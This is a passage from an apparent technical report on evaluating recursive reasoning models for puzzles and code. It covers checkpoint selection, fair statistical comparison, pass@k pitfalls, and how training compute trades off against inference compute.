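The second reversal came from the 20-layer model getting worse. Its held-out error fell to 1.15 at epoch 20 and then rose to 1.45, while its error on the training programs kept falling. It was memorising. The recursive model had the highest training error of the three at epoch 40 and the lowest held-out error. Sirivella and colleagues therefore picked each model's snapshot by its error on a separate validation set, which gave one consistent ranking:

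| Model | Chosen epoch | Held-out error | Judged quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 40 (28 for one seed) | 1.277 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, same parameters | 40 | 1.379 | 2.49 |
| 20 layers, same depth | 20 | 1.154 | 3.12 |

The recursive model closes 45% of the gap in error between the two controls and 57% of the gap in quality. The quality scores come from a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated 250 generated programs per snapshot. The data includes no tests, so nobody checked whether the programs work, and most probably don't, given scores around 3 out of 10.

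The result depended on the measure as well as the epoch. Between epochs 20 and 40, the 20-layer model's error rose by a quarter, but its judged quality fell only from 3.12 to 3.01. At epoch 40, the recursive model had lower error, but the 20-layer model had higher judged quality.

Although the ranking was consistent, a longer run might change the order of the recursive and two-layer models. Both were still improving at epoch 40, and the gap between them had shrunk from about 1.0 to 0.1. The recursive model was also trained with a loss after each of its three refinement steps, unlike either control, so Sirivella and colleagues credit the whole configuration rather than recursion alone.

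The comparison of training with longer inference is incomplete. The study trained the recursive model with three refinement steps but used only one at inference, so the results don't show whether a second or third step at inference would have helped.

They also timed training updates, which took 3.0 seconds for the recursive model, 1.25 for the 20-layer model and 0.017 for the two-layer control. The recursive model's update therefore took about 175 times as long as that of the control, which has the same parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the layer counts, by which it should take only about 20 times as long. The 20-layer model's update should take about ten times as long as the control's, but the measured ratio is 74. The recursive model's update took 2.4 times as long as the 20-layer model's, which is much closer to the ratio of 2 expected from the layer counts.

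### Choosing settings without the answers

Tuning a setting on the test answers gives a method an advantage that it won't have on new problems. Sghaier and colleagues chose PTRM's noise level after a sweep that included 1,000 Sudokus from the test set. This probably did little harm on Sudoku, because accuracy stayed at 98.5% for every noise level up to 0.3. But it fell to 80.0% at 1.0, the level they used for mazes. Someone with a new kind of puzzle would therefore need labelled examples to find the right level, and a fair score should come from puzzles not used in that search.

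Illouz discloses that he tuned PTRM, the rival method, on the labels of the same puzzles he reports results for. This biased the comparison against his own method, GAR, which still scored higher. When some bias is unavoidable, it is safest to let it favour the method the paper argues against.

Choosing the best saved weights raises the same problem. On Sudoku, Glass and colleagues chose them using 10,368 test puzzles. Chance moves a score on that many puzzles by only about 0.3 points, so choosing this way gives only a small advantage. On PPBench, the standard error was 2.2 points for the 393 test puzzles and 6.3 points for the 61 in the golden set. A single TRM training run scored 67.2% on the golden set at its best evaluation, 57.4% at its last, and 60.7% on average over the second half of training. Glass and colleagues report all three figures. The average is less inflated by selection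 than the best evaluation, and it varies less by chance than the last.

Scores that count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right need the most care. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This score assumes a perfect judge that always recognises the right answer. A short program can do this for Sudoku, but on mazes the answers chosen by PTRM's halting head scored 11 points below a perfect judge's. A comparison should therefore use the score that a user could actually get. A perfect-judge score is still useful as an upper limit for a rival. With 64 retries, GAR beat the perfect-judge score of every PTRM configuration that Illouz ran, so choosing better among PTRM's attempts could not have reversed the result.

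The formula is also inaccurate when p is an average over problems. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 20%, from which the formula predicts 89% for ten attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because more attempts don't help on the problems the model never solves. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by fitting a distribution of success rates across problems.

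### Comparing the same puzzles

A fair comparison tests both methods on the same puzzles and compares the results puzzle by puzzle. If only the old method solves b of the puzzles and only the new one solves c, the remaining puzzles give no information about which method is better. If the methods are equally good, each of the b + c puzzles is equally likely to have been solved by either one. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

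Illouz's 48-step run on PPBench gained 8 puzzles and lost 10, a split that could easily happen by chance (p is about 0.8). GAR and a version that randomises the reasoning state z instead of the answer state y disagreed on 52 Sudokus, and GAR was right on 49 of them. That split would almost never happen by chance, although the 52 come from three repeats on the same 1,000 Sudokus, so some puzzles are counted more than once.

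Reporting b and c separately also shows losses that the average hides. A single noisy PTRM run raised Illouz's Sudoku accuracy from 85.9% to 87.7%, a net gain of 18 puzzles per 1,000. Per 1,000 puzzles, the run solved about 47 that the standard pass had missed and failed on 29 that the standard pass had solved.

Another technique, the paired bootstrap, draws a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the difference between the methods. Thousands of draws give a range for the true difference. Illouz used it, as did Sukthanker and Cameron. Testing many depths raises the chance of a lucky result, so Sukthanker and Cameron also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Illouz did not correct for this.

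Neither test accounts for variation between training runs. Illouz's error bars come from three random seeds for the noise on a single trained model per benchmark, so they support a claim about those weights. A claim about a training recipe needs several trained models. Sirivella and colleagues had three per recipe, but they mostly report whether all three agreed on which recipe was better. If two recipes were equally good, three seeds would agree by chance one time in four, and six seeds one time in 32. Their results on prediction error are stronger than the agreement alone suggests, because the gaps between models were many times larger than the spread between seeds.

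Finally, the benchmark has to leave room for the gain, as Sukthanker and Cameron confirmed for their looped language models. For puzzles, a quick check is to count those that only one of the two methods solves. If the new method solves every puzzle the old one did, it must solve at least six more before McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05. A rise from 99.4% to 99.7% on 1,000 Sudokus is only three more, which is too few. At that rate, the test would need at least 2,000 puzzles to expect six. Sudoku-Extreme has more than 400,000, so researchers who report results this close to 100% can easily use more than 1,000.

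### Paying once or paying per answer

A developer pays for training once, while extra steps add compute to every answer. Glass and colleagues describe their Sudoku recipe in enough detail to put both costs in the same unit:

- Training makes 65,104 weight updates, each with one refinement step on 768 puzzles, or about 50 million refinement steps in all.
- Each step makes 21 calls to the network, and 7 of them carry gradients. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. One training step is therefore worth 21 + 2 × 7 = 35 forward calls.
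- A standard pass makes 16 × 21 = 336 calls, so the whole training run is worth 50 million × 35 / 336, or about 5.2 million standard passes.

Running 64 steps instead of 16 adds three standard passes to each answer. Doubling the training compute therefore costs as much as the longer runs on about 1.7 million answers. In general,

break-even number of answers = extra training compute / extra compute per answer

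with both in standard passes. The result depends heavily on how a method uses its extra compute.

| Method on Sudoku-Extreme | Extra passes per answer | Answers worth one more training run |
|---|---|---|
| 64 steps on every puzzle | 3 | 1.7 million |
| 512 steps on every puzzle | 31 | 168,000 |
| PTRM, 100 attempts of 64 steps | 399 | 13,000 |
| GAR, retries only on rejected puzzles | 1.03 | 5.1 million |

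For someone who needs a few thousand answers, even PTRM's most compute-intensive setting uses less compute than a second training run. A service that answers millions of puzzles a day would soon save more compute than the second run used, provided that the run made extra steps unnecessary.

That condition is the weak point of the calculation. Doubling the length of this run would probably not help, since TRM's accuracy on new Sudokus was already falling by the end of the normal schedule. The extra compute would have to go to something else, such as more seeds or a search for a better training recipe. A search that needs 20 training runs takes as much compute as 64-step inference on about 35 million answers. But once someone publishes a training change that leaves the compute per run unchanged, as STRM's slow readout does, others can use it with almost no extra compute.

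The compute requirements also vary by problem. Glass and colleagues' PPBench recipe makes 242,300 updates with 15 calls per step, 5 of them with gradients, which the same arithmetic puts at about 19 million standard passes. Running all 422,786 Sudoku test puzzles to step 512 would take 13.5 million standard passes, more than two and a half times as many as training the Sudoku model. A random sample of 2,000 puzzles takes about 1% of the training compute, so a wide range of depths can be tested even with many seeds.

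An application with a deadline may also have to rule out long runs, even if they use little compute in total, because the steps must run one after another.

### Exchange rates

Researchers have measured how training and inference compute trade off in other systems. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play the board game Hex. These agents combine a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. Jones trained every agent with a search of 64 positions, or nodes, and then tested agents on the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less compute at test time, down to a search of a single node.

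Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training. He explains that it doesn't because search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play across all positions. The same reasoning applies to recursive models, where a longer run works on one Sudoku and a weight update has to help with all of them. But the rate compares the compute for a whole training run with the compute for a single decision, so which route takes less compute overall still depends on how many decisions the model makes.

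Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between search and training changes with skill. For weak agents, about 40 times more search replaced a tenfold increase in training. Near perfect play, cutting search by a factor of 13 took 40 times more training. At perfect play, only one combination of the two was efficient, so there was no trade to make. Many Sudoku scores are near 100%, where a rate measured at 85% may not hold.

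Across five techniques, Epoch AI estimated that 10 to 100 times more inference compute can usually replace a tenfold increase in training compute. If a program can check answers with little compute, 100,000 to a million times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Epoch AI had seen this larger tradeoff only in programming and formal proofs. Sudoku answers can also be checked this way, but ARC answers cannot. Epoch AI also expects two techniques that work in the same way to save less together than the sum of their separate savings, which this report calls a negative interaction.

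Later estimates for language models are similar but have little evidence behind them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates ten times more inference with about 3 to 10 times more pretraining, but it takes this from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared reasoning models on a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% with 111,300 tokens, while those trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, close to Jones's 15. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a larger model does more work for each one.

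The rate looks very different for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an estimate by Toby Ord, who compared two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is cautious about this estimate because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

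Roberts and colleagues go further and choose the model size N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. One of their two formulas predicts the error on a task, defined as the negative logarithm of pass@k, as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

where the other letters are fitted constants. At a fixed size, training and extra attempts appear in separate terms, so the formula assumes that neither changes what the other is worth. The interaction on this scale is zero by construction. Their other formula models accuracy directly and lets the value of extra attempts depend on how well the model was trained. Both recommend smaller models with much more training than usual, because a small model can make more attempts for the same compute. The fits come from 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, and all of them assume a perfect judge.

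None of these rates can be applied directly to TRM, because they come from systems in which more training reliably helped, whereas a TRM trained on 1,000 Sudokus eventually gets worse with more training. Measuring a rate for recursive models would require training on increasingly large datasets, with compute proportional to dataset size, and testing every model over the same range of depths. The 3.8 million distinct Sudokus that Hakimi used for RSM are enough for this experiment.
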